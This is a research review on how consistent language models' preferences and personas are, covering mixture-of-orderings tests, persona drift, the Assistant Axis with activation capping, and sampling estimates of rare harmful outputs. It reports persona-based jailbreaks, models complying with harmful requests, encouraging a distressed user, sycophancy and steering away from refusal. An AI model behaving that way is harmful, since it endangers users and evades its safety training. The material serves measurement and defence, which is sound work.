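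In most cases, the mixture also predicted left-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry scale, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. The extra components are therefore unlikely to have just fitted noise.

### Does the transitivity test rule out a single scale?

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain these choices if the noise is independent and identically distributed, meaning that every option has the same kind and amount of noise. That conclusion is sound, but they also say they have ruled out the model of Mazeika and colleagues. In that model, the amount of noise can differ between options, so choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity even with a single set of means.

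Take three options with means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0, 0 and 10:

| Comparison | Calculation | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|
| First against second | no noise | 100% |
| Second against third | $\Phi(1/10)$ | 54% |
| First against third | $\Phi(2/10)$ | 58% |

Strong stochastic transitivity would require 100% in the last row, which is 42 points above the observed figure. Yet there is only one underlying ordering, and the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time in every comparison.

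For some models, the noise could plausibly be larger for some outcomes than for others. An outcome such as AIs gaining the right to own property can be read in more ways than receiving a kayak, so its score might vary more. The decoder can't cause this when the answer is one token, because it adds equal noise to every option. But some of the seven models reason before answering, and a sampled chain of thought could lead to a different reading each time.

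The simulated choices in the transitivity test depend only on the gap in average win rates, so they don't allow for unequal noise. The single-scale models in the prediction test don't allow for it either. Chawla and colleagues have therefore shown that several orderings do better than one ordering with equal noise, but they haven't compared them with the obvious alternative, one ordering with unequal noise.

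A majority cycle would be stronger evidence, because the formula used by Mazeika and colleagues rules it out whatever the variances are. Chawla and colleagues give one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But 50 people can form 19,600 triples, and when choices are close to even, some cycles will appear in the samples by chance. Chawla and colleagues don't report whether majority cycles were more common than chance would predict.

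*Do large language models rank moral values?* avoids this problem by reading probabilities directly from the first token, which leaves no sampling error. It tested five models on choices between violations of seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ordering. The other 24 contained majority cycles, so the model of Mazeika and colleagues can't fit them. Every choice followed a single ordering with a probability of at least 90% in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2.

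Even a real majority cycle can come from some kinds of noise around fixed averages. For example, three three-sided dice could be numbered 2, 4, 9, then 1, 6, 8, then 3, 5, 7. Each die averages 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. The dice's noise is independent but has a different shape for each die. So the 24 sets rule out normally distributed noise around one scale, but they don't by themselves show that the model has several orderings.

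### Choices that fit neither account

The same study tested whether any mixture of orderings, with any weights, could produce the probabilities. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed. Some sets that fit a single ordering by majority fail this test. For example, if a model chooses A over B 95% of the time and B over C 95% of the time, at least 90% of the orderings in any mixture must put A above C. If the model chooses A over C only 55% of the time, no mixture can explain its choices.

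The 47 sets that failed are evidence against both accounts, because noise around a single scale is itself a mixture of orderings. The three dice can't explain these sets either, since each roll of all three puts the dice in some order.

The test is strict, because one small violation among seven principles is enough to fail a set. Each set also used only one presentation order, so a preference for the first or second position could have caused some of the failures. After averaging each model's 12 sets, the researchers found that four of the five models passed both tests, but they regard this as an artefact of averaging. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets' rankings.

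A third account is that an option's score depends on the alternative it is compared with, so it has no fixed score, even a noisy one. Buchanan and Foster found direct evidence of this when they asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Rankings were mostly consistent, and 86 to 100% of the triples they could test had no cycles. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the relative odds of choosing the original two in every model.

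Gemma 4 31B may be another example. The fitted mixture had only one ordering for its answers to the moral dilemmas, but those answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity. Gemma 4's excess shortfall was larger than that of GPT-OSS 20B, which had nearly four components. The fitted mixture therefore doesn't account for Gemma 4's violations.

### Are the components personas?

A mixture that fits well does not show that a network contains separate personas. Suppose half of a model's samples rank three options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50/50, just as it would if the model chose at random each time. Pairwise counts therefore can't distinguish a model with two firm, opposite views from one with no view, so the components that a mixture model finds depend partly on its built-in assumptions.

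The results for city populations show that treating each component as a persona would be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 14B had about three components on this task. In two of them Denver was the third-largest of the 50 cities, and in the most common one it was 41st. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular cities, but they interpret the components in moral dilemmas as different systems of value. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases and doesn't distinguish confusion from disagreement. Some of the moral components could also reflect confusion, for example about what a short description of a person implies.

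There are also practical reasons to doubt the counts. The researchers pooled all four wordings, half of which gave the model a role to play, so a component could reflect one wording instead of chance differences between samples. They also allowed at most five components. In tests on artificial data, their method recovered up to four components reliably but was less accurate with five, which makes the 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B hard to interpret. They acknowledge that models behave as if they had several orderings, that this doesn't show what mechanism is responsible, and that nobody has yet checked the components against reasoning text or activations.

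How a model generates text also limits what a mixture could be. Since all samples of a prompt start from the same activations, no persona can have been selected at random before the first token. If the answer is a single token, a mixture can only mean that the model's probabilities blend the answers of several preference orderings. If the model reasons first, sampling the early tokens could select one persona, but responses that each contain only one choice can't show this. Researchers would need to check whether several choices within one response follow the same ordering, and even then, the model might be keeping its later choices consistent with its first.

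### Do the preferences extend to new cases?

If a model has a stable scale, that scale should also hold for variations on the outcomes that researchers used to fit it. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?* with outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best, such as a recession that gets milder at every step. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions, and the researchers kept only the ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, put in the intended order.

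They then compared every step of every ladder with 30 other statements, asking each question ten times in each order. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often each of the seven steps beat one statement. A curve passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved. Win rates of 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 75 and 90% would pass, but changing 65 to 48 would make the curve fail.

| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
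|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. So they could usually tell which version was better, but often did not apply that ordering when comparing the versions with something else. For example, a model's choices might form a cycle in which it chooses a mild recession over a severe one, the severe recession over a third outcome, and the third outcome over the mild recession.

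Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so sampling noise should explain few of these failures. A random choice between personas wouldn't explain them either, because it also requires sampling. The failures fit better with the view that an outcome's score depends on what it is compared with.

The pass rate understates the models' coherence in one way and overstates it in another. A single small dip fails a curve, even though the curves mostly rose. On average, the closest curve that never falls explained about 93% of the variation. But a flat curve passes, so a model that chooses the other statement at every step gets a perfect score on that curve without responding to the ladder. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest pass rate in the table, but its average curves were notably flat, and with reasoning on, only 58% of its curves had a statistically detectable upward trend.

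The results also complicate the finding that coherence rises with scale, because GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. However, Mazeika and colleagues tested whether choices among a fixed set of varied outcomes fit together, while Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model responds consistently to small changes in one outcome. A model could improve at the first without improving at the second.

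Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models in the table, by as much as 33 percentage points in GPT-5.4 Nano. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out an ordering the model already has, because the gains tended to be smallest on subjects where the models were least coherent, such as religion and personal freedom. But religion had only one ladder and personal freedom only three, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

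Some of the gain may come from flatter curves. In all six models, fewer curves had a detectable upward trend when reasoning was on. For Nano, the share fell from 86% to 77%, much less than its pass rate rose, so most of its improvement is probably real. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the pass rate rose by 20 points while the share of curves with a detectable trend fell by 12 points, so we can be less sure that its improvement is real.

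## Do long conversations drift by chance or in a predictable direction?

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its usual persona during a conversation. For example, a chatbot may start out as a helpful professional and, after many messages from a lonely user, promise to stay with that user forever. The subject of a conversation predicts some of this drift. Chance may explain much of the rest, but few experiments can show how much.

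### Average movement and spread

Suppose 100 users open with the same message, and by its twentieth reply the model has moved an average of 2 points on a scale from 0 (its usual persona) to 10 (a completely different one). Every conversation may have moved 2 points, or 80 may have stayed at 0 while 20 moved to 10. The persona a user ends up with depends on chance only in the second case.

The spread between conversations reveals chance only if they begin identically. If 20 users had written about grief and 80 about exams, the subject could explain the whole difference. For a position $x_t$ at turn $t$, the variance across all conversations has two parts:

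$$\mathrm{Var}(x_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x_t \mid \text{opening})\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_t \mid \text{opening}]\big)$$

Long conversations with the same opening differ by chance, while those with different openings also differ because of the opening. Most studies of drift run each opening only once, so they can't separate these two sources of variation. Many also use a second language model to play the user. Its messages are sampled too, so even repeated runs of the same opening mix chance from both models.

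### Attention decay

*Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talked to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own standing instruction, such as "Always reply in French". To test whether a copy still followed its instruction at a given round, the researchers replaced the other copy's message with a test question and sampled a new reply. Across 200 conversations with randomly paired instructions, average adherence fell markedly within the eight rounds, and the model began to follow its partner's instruction.

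Li and colleagues suggested that the cause lay in attention. An attention head gives every earlier token $i$ a weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ when it processes token $t$, and the weights sum to one. The share that goes to an instruction of $n$ tokens is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

In a smaller LLaMA model, this share of attention stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The researchers acknowledged that this showed only that attention decay and drift happen together. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes two later suggestions, that models may be poor at suppressing competing material as a conversation grows and that a trained tendency to please the user may make this worse.

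If an instruction loses its influence, the model should fall back on its default behaviour. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues saw this happen in conversations of more than 100 rounds (*Persistent Personas?*, 2025). They told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and gave them personality questionnaires at ten points during each conversation. The answers moved away from the character's traits and towards the answers the same model gave with no character assigned. They used a temperature of zero, so the results show the direction of drift but not the spread that sampling would produce.

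Developers worry most about drift away from the default persona in conversations that never had a standing instruction, and attention decay can't explain that drift.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions under every instruction. They discarded responses that didn't fit the role and averaged the activations of the rest to get one vector, or list of numbers, for each role. They did the same for the model behaving normally.

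The direction along which the role vectors differed most was very similar in the three models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The models' normal behaviour lay close to the consultants' extreme. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activations in normal behaviour and the average over the $K$ roles that the model fully played:

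$$v = \bar h_{\text{Assistant}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar h_k$$

Steering activations away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was asked its name while playing a debugger, the unsteered model identified itself as Qwen, but the steered model identified itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years' experience.

The researchers then had other language models play users in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. On average, the tested models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Requests for checklists, explanations and edits kept them near the Assistant end, while emotional confessions and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved them away. This fits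 the Bayesian account of personas, since people often ask consultants for checklists but rarely ask them "what the air tastes like".

A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in the position of the model's next reply, but only 10% of the variance in how far that reply moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message and much less on its previous position. If so, a chance shift in position would soon fade. But the regression is weak evidence for this, because messages in a therapy conversation tend to resemble each other, so the latest one also indicates what kind of conversation came before it. A more direct test would be to send the same message after different histories.

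One of their case studies comes closer to measuring chance. A user told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical information. Several ordinary how-to questions then brought its activations back to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the samples, so the response any one user received would still have depended on chance even though the model's average position had recovered.

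### Limiting activations along the axis

Activation capping is a way to stop a model from moving too far from the Assistant end. If $h$ is the activation at some layer, $v$ is the axis scaled to length one and $\tau$ is a threshold, capping replaces $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the activation's position along the axis. If the threshold is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and the position becomes 5. Positions above 5 don't change. Lu and colleagues applied this at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

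The researchers tested capping on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. These jailbreaks told the model to adopt a persona that would comply with harmful requests. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter would still have worked with capping. The researchers chose the layers and threshold using results from these same tests, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

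The evidence for unintended drift consists of individual conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was awakening. In another, Llama welcomed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on, the models replied more responsibly. But these conversations had gone badly the first time, and some might have gone better on a second run even without capping. We would need uncapped replays to know how much capping helped.

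### What happens in long coding sessions?

Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but those conversations lasted at most 15 turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real working sessions, mostly in software engineering, with up to 2,484 user turns. At various points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect later ones. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of similar length and structure.

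The main test had five questions, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3, giving 3 to an answer that disclaimed personal preferences and 0 to one that simply chose Python. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all twelve points, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's small Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 120B. Neither the company that made a model nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of its gap. Newer models differed just as much in a smaller test on ten sessions, where Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, Claude Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01.

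"Drift" may be the wrong word for this shift, which is predictable and shows little sign of path dependence. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was already 0.68 after one step of the agent's work, and in Sonnet 4.6 it appeared between steps 5 and 25. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Replacing the session's text with a different real session, or shuffling it, produced about the same gap. So the models seem to respond to the presence of real work in the prompt, largely regardless of what that work was or how long it has lasted.

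The experiment couldn't have revealed much path dependence, however, because each model read a fixed transcript. In the main session, most of the 23 models read Claude's words instead of their own. Nobody reran a session from the start to see whether a different series of sampled replies would have produced a different result.

The size of the effect also depends on which judge scores it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the average gap over all 57 sessions was 0.17 from the main judge, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, with a consensus of 0.04. The judges agreed, however, that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8.

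### A short corrective exchange

Ding and colleagues also inserted a correction of about 78 tokens just before the question. It reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then gave an example of a one-line answer to a programming request. Scores rose almost to the maximum in nearly every model. These are the averages for four Claude models:

| Model | After filler | After the session | After the session and correction |
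|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | 3.00 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 3.00 |
| Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 2.77 |

Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Its negligible gap is therefore weak evidence that it is the most stable of the four models. The correction then raised its score to 2.77, far above where it had started. Because the correction tells the model to deny having preferences, and the test gives such denials higher scores, it is misleading to say that the correction restores a model's original persona.

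In a separate test on Sonnet 5, the score was 1.54 without an insertion and 2.91 with the correction. Inserting exchanges with the same structure but on unrelated topics, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any brief, orderly interruption. Stating the instruction twice, once before the session and once just before the question, worked slightly better than the correction, scoring 2.99.

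The researchers also steered Qwen 3 32B back along Lu and colleagues' axis. Its activations returned towards the Assistant end, but its answers didn't recover, and the score fell by 0.24. This suggests that a model's position on the axis is distinct from its willingness to name a favourite programming language. It doesn't refute the axis, because the researchers tried only one layer and a few steering strengths.

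### Do conversations end in the same place?

In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system approaches from many starting points and then stays near. Whether early tokens matter in the long run depends on how many attractors a conversation has.

Suppose first that there is one, at position $a$, and that each turn removes a fixed share of the distance to it and adds a random disturbance $\epsilon_t$:

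$$x_{t+1} - a = \rho\,(x_t - a) + \epsilon_t$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, 11% of an early difference between two conversations remains after ten turns and about 1% after twenty. Two reruns would still differ because every turn adds a new disturbance, but the difference would come mostly from recent turns. The spread between reruns would grow at first and then level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) reports this kind of levelling off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer conversations, and reports that reminding the model of its goal made drift settle at a lower level.

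Now suppose there are two attractors, at 0 and 10, and the first reply has a 0.6 probability of putting the conversation on the side of the attractor at 0. If later disturbances are too small to push it across the boundary, 60% of conversations end near 0 and 40% near 10. The average final position would be 4, even though no conversation ends there. A few early tokens determine the outcome, and their effect grows with every turn until the conversation settles.

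Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors by having two copies of a model debate each of 20 topics, usually for 20 turns. They converted each response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and tested whether each model's final responses formed a separate region. Their separation score is the average squared distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own final responses. The score was above 1 for all eight models, which they take as evidence of separate regions.

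That threshold is too easy to pass. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of two groups of points and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are their centres, the score works out as

$$S_A = \frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B\rVert^2}{W_A}$$

This score can't be below 1, and two identical groups would score 2. Calculating from the published figures, the squared distance between Claude Haiku's centre and its nearest rival's was about 0.32, against a spread of 0.30 in Haiku's own endpoints. For Grok 4.1, the squared distance was 0.10 and the spread was 0.31, so its endpoints were widely scattered relative to the gap between centres. When the researchers grouped the endpoints by model, a standard clustering measure that runs from −1 to 1 came to only 0.07. Even that value would rarely arise by chance, so the models do have characteristic endings, but the regions they fall in are broad and overlapping.

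Different topics did not generally lead to the same ending either. The spread between topics shrank over the debate in three models, by 40% for Gemini Flash, and grew in the other five. These figures are rough because the spread at the first turn is identical in six of the eight models, which suggests it reflects the researchers' opening messages rather than anything the models wrote.

Ko and Geiping tested for chance by repeating some debates with three random seeds, and the debates returned to similar regions. This measures the spread from identical starts, but only on a small scale. They also replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones, and the models still diverged from each other, so the instruction to argue can't be the only cause of the regions.

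The other participant also affects where a conversation ends. When two different models debated, their endings were 24% closer together on average than when each debated its own copy. Claude Haiku moved least, and its partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Haiku often does. Where a model ends up with its own copy may therefore be a poor predictor of where it would end up with a human user.

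### Reruns from the same start

Other experiments suggest that small early differences can grow. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of language models discuss 12 policy scenarios and make recommendations. On the researchers' own servers, where they had removed all randomness, exact reruns produced identical discussions. But when they slightly reworded a scenario without changing its meaning, the discussions gradually diverged and often ended in a different recommendation. On commercial services, committees with identical prompts diverged even at temperature zero.

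A transcript that reproduces exactly can therefore still be fragile. *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation* (2026) makes the same distinction, and looks for fragile places by finding tokens that only narrowly beat the runner-up. It studies committees in which several models read each other's messages, so a small difference has more chances to spread than in a conversation with one user.

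The findings of Shimao and colleagues and those of Ko and Geiping could both be right, because a discussion may settle into the same manner every time and still reach different recommendations.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Over five messages, a simulated user pressed each model to accept a weak claim or give undeserved praise, adapting to each reply. The paper reports how often each model failed, but a failure rate alone can't show how much chance is involved. A rate of 30% could mean that every scenario fails in 30% of runs or that the same 30% of scenarios fail every time. Only rerunning each scenario could distinguish the two.

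### Does drift change value judgements?

The best-documented changes are in style and self-description. In six models that drifted in Ding and colleagues' main session, the average gap was 0.09 on questions such as "Who are you?", 0.42 on personal tastes, and 0.63 on questions such as "Are we friends?" Answers to simple factual questions didn't change. None of the 25 questions required the model to weigh one moral consideration against another, so a large gap doesn't show that the model's values changed.

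But drift can affect what a model will do. Lu and colleagues had models play each of the 275 roles for one turn, then made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. The role also mattered. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing the demon complied more often. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona, but is a poor guide to the new persona's values.

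Drift can also make a model safer. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models playing fictional characters were at first more likely than usual to answer harmful questions. As the conversation went on, the models stayed in character less and refused more often, approaching their normal refusal rate.

Ko and Geiping measured opinions directly by asking the models after each turn how far they agreed with statements about the topic, such as the death penalty or assisted dying. When the models had neutral roles, each settled at its own level of support and did not become steadily more extreme. When different models debated from assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions, and some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok's responses from the two sides grew more alike in their overall character, but its stated opinions remained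 different.

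## How should a model's values be measured when one sample is not enough?

When samples disagree, an obvious remedy is self-consistency, which takes the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) designed it for questions with a right answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, they had models reason through each problem 40 times. On a set of school maths problems, PaLM-540B, then one of Google's largest models, got 56.5% right with a single response at temperature zero and 74.4% right with self-consistency.

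Voting works when correct chains of thought reach the same answer and mistaken ones reach different answers. Suppose a model solves a problem in 40% of samples and gives each of six wrong answers in 10%. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 16 votes and each wrong answer about four. The vote is almost always correct, although most of the samples are wrong.

If all the mistakes led to the same wrong answer, that answer would get about 24 votes and usually win. Voting makes a model more certain to give its most common answer, whether or not it is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting did harm on 57% of 198 graduate-level science problems for one family of small models and on 66% for another. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting raised agents' accuracy by at most two percentage points, because an early wrong action tended to lead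 to the same wrong answer in run after run. Discarding the questions on which three runs disagreed worked better. Accuracy on the remaining questions was 6 to 14 points higher for three of the four models, though they then answered only 54 to 62% of the questions.

Voting also helps less now that models solve many of the original test problems on the first attempt. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that combining 20 samples from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost about 20 times as much as taking one and raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250.

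A question about values may have no right answer for the samples to converge on, and then a vote mainly hides how divided they are. If an option has probability $p$ in each sample, it wins a two-way vote among an odd number $n$ of samples with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) applies Condorcet's jury formula to voting among language models. By this formula, if 60% of a model's samples favour closing the city centre to cars, a majority will favour closure in 79% of votes with 15 samples and 98% of votes with 101 samples. Someone who tested the model with a 101-sample vote would nearly always report that it supports closure, and would report the same of a model that supports closure in 99% of samples. But each user receives one sample, so 40% of them would still read a case against closure. The vote describes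 what users get only if the product also uses a majority vote to choose its reply.

People who label data for training face a similar choice. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that when annotators disagree about a subjective matter, such as whether a comment is toxic, a majority vote treats minority views as noise, and it favours keeping the whole distribution of labels. Part of that argument is about fairness to the people outvoted, which doesn't apply to a model's minority samples because they don't represent any group of people. But taking a majority vote over a model's samples loses the same kind of information, and the distribution is what we want to measure.

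### What a clean record rules out

Many tests of values look for a failure, such as helping with a crime, and report that none occurred. If a model fails on a prompt with probability $q$, then $n$ samples are all clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

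$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean samples | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

If there are no failures in $n$ samples, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is above about 20. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 samples with no failures.

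The most common formula for a margin of error, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, is unreliable when there are few samples. If a model shows no failures in three samples, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against methods based on the central limit theorem, including this one, when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

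Rare failures matter because people use these systems so often. A failure with a probability of one in 1,000 will occur at least once in 1,000 uses with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. (It is a coincidence that this matches the figure for three clean samples.)

In the study of refusals by four small models, Larsen recommends at least three samples per prompt for "95% reliability". Larsen treated the most common label among all 20 responses to a prompt as correct, drew smaller sets from those 20, and checked how often each set's most common label matched it. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched on 92.5% of prompts, three on 95.1% and ten on 97.8%. Three samples without a failure therefore don't show that the failure rate is at most 5%.

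A test can therefore meet this standard and still miss a serious problem. If a model complies with a harmful request 30% of the time, its most common response is a refusal. Three samples will contain at least two refusals 78% of the time, which is the correct result under Larsen's method. But a user who asks the model three times has a 66% chance of getting it to comply at least once.

The paper's abstract now recommends more samples at higher temperatures, although its conclusion still recommends at least three. The evidence for the newer advice is partly circular, because Larsen had only five responses per prompt at temperature 1 and reports that more than 97% agreement requires all five, but a set of five agrees with itself by definition. The abstract also recommends a single sample at temperature zero, which makes sense only for a product that runs at that temperature.

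Three samples per prompt are usually enough to find a model's most common response, which may be sufficient for ranking models. But they are too few to estimate well how often the model responds differently.

### Two models that both fail 10% of the time

Suppose that model A fails 10% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on a tenth of prompts and never on the rest. If we draw 1,000 prompts at random and take one sample for each, both models will fail about 100 times. Even the chance variation in that number is the same for both, so no analysis of the results could tell the models apart. A second sample for each prompt makes the difference obvious:

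| Result of two samples | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 810 prompts | 900 prompts |
| One failure | 180 prompts | 0 prompts |
| Two failures | 10 prompts | 100 prompts |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the total variance of test scores into variance between prompts and variance between samples of the same prompt. The variance between conversations can likewise be divided into a part due to their openings and a part due to chance. Models A and B both have a total variance of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, but all of it is between samples for model A and between prompts for model B.

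The two models need different remedies. A majority vote of three samples would cut model A's failure rate to 2.8% but leave model B's at 10%. A user who kept asking model A for something harmful would have a 90% chance of getting it within 22 attempts, whatever the request, while model B would refuse nine requests in ten however often the user asked. Model B's developer could look for a common feature in the prompts that fail, but the prompts on which model A fails have no such feature.

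They also support different conclusions about values. If model B usually puts clean air above trade, but always puts trade first when a question mentions small family shops, it may have a consistent exception that belongs in any description of its values. Model A's lapses follow no such rule and could come from noise around one preference or from a mixture of preferences. Most real models probably fall between the two. In Larsen's data, for example, changes of answer were concentrated in a minority of requests, but many of those requests got mixed responses.

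### How can testers estimate very rare outputs?

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests. They collected one response at temperature 0 and then 10,000 at temperature 1, and used another model to judge which responses were harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
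|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, a model that never produced anything harmful would still appear to fail at least once on 63% of requests. The judge's error rate on Olmo 3's responses must be lower than that, because otherwise more requests would have been flagged, but some of the rarest failures in the table could still be the judge's mistakes.

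Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is too expensive for routine use. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. They make a second version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. If $p(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the original model writes response $\mathbf{x}$, $q(\mathbf{x})$ is the probability that the altered version does, and $h(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

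$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}\, h(\mathbf{x}_i)$$

For example, suppose that 50 of 500 samples from the altered version are harmful, and that the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. Each harmful response then counts as 0.001 instead of 1. The estimate is $50 \times 0.001 / 500$, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful responses at all. (In practice, the ratio differs from one response to the next.)

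The researchers alter the model by steering its activations away from refusal. If the altered version behaves too differently, it will mostly write harmful responses that the original would almost never produce, and a few samples with very large ratios will dominate the estimate. To limit the difference, they blend the two versions' probabilities at each token. They can also let the altered version write only the first tokens of a response and have the original write the rest. Path dependence makes this useful, because an opening that doesn't refuse can be enough to make a harmful continuation likely.

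Angell and colleagues used this method to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples with a tenth to a twentieth as many. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering. The smallest estimates, including one of about five in a trillion, are unconfirmed because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them.

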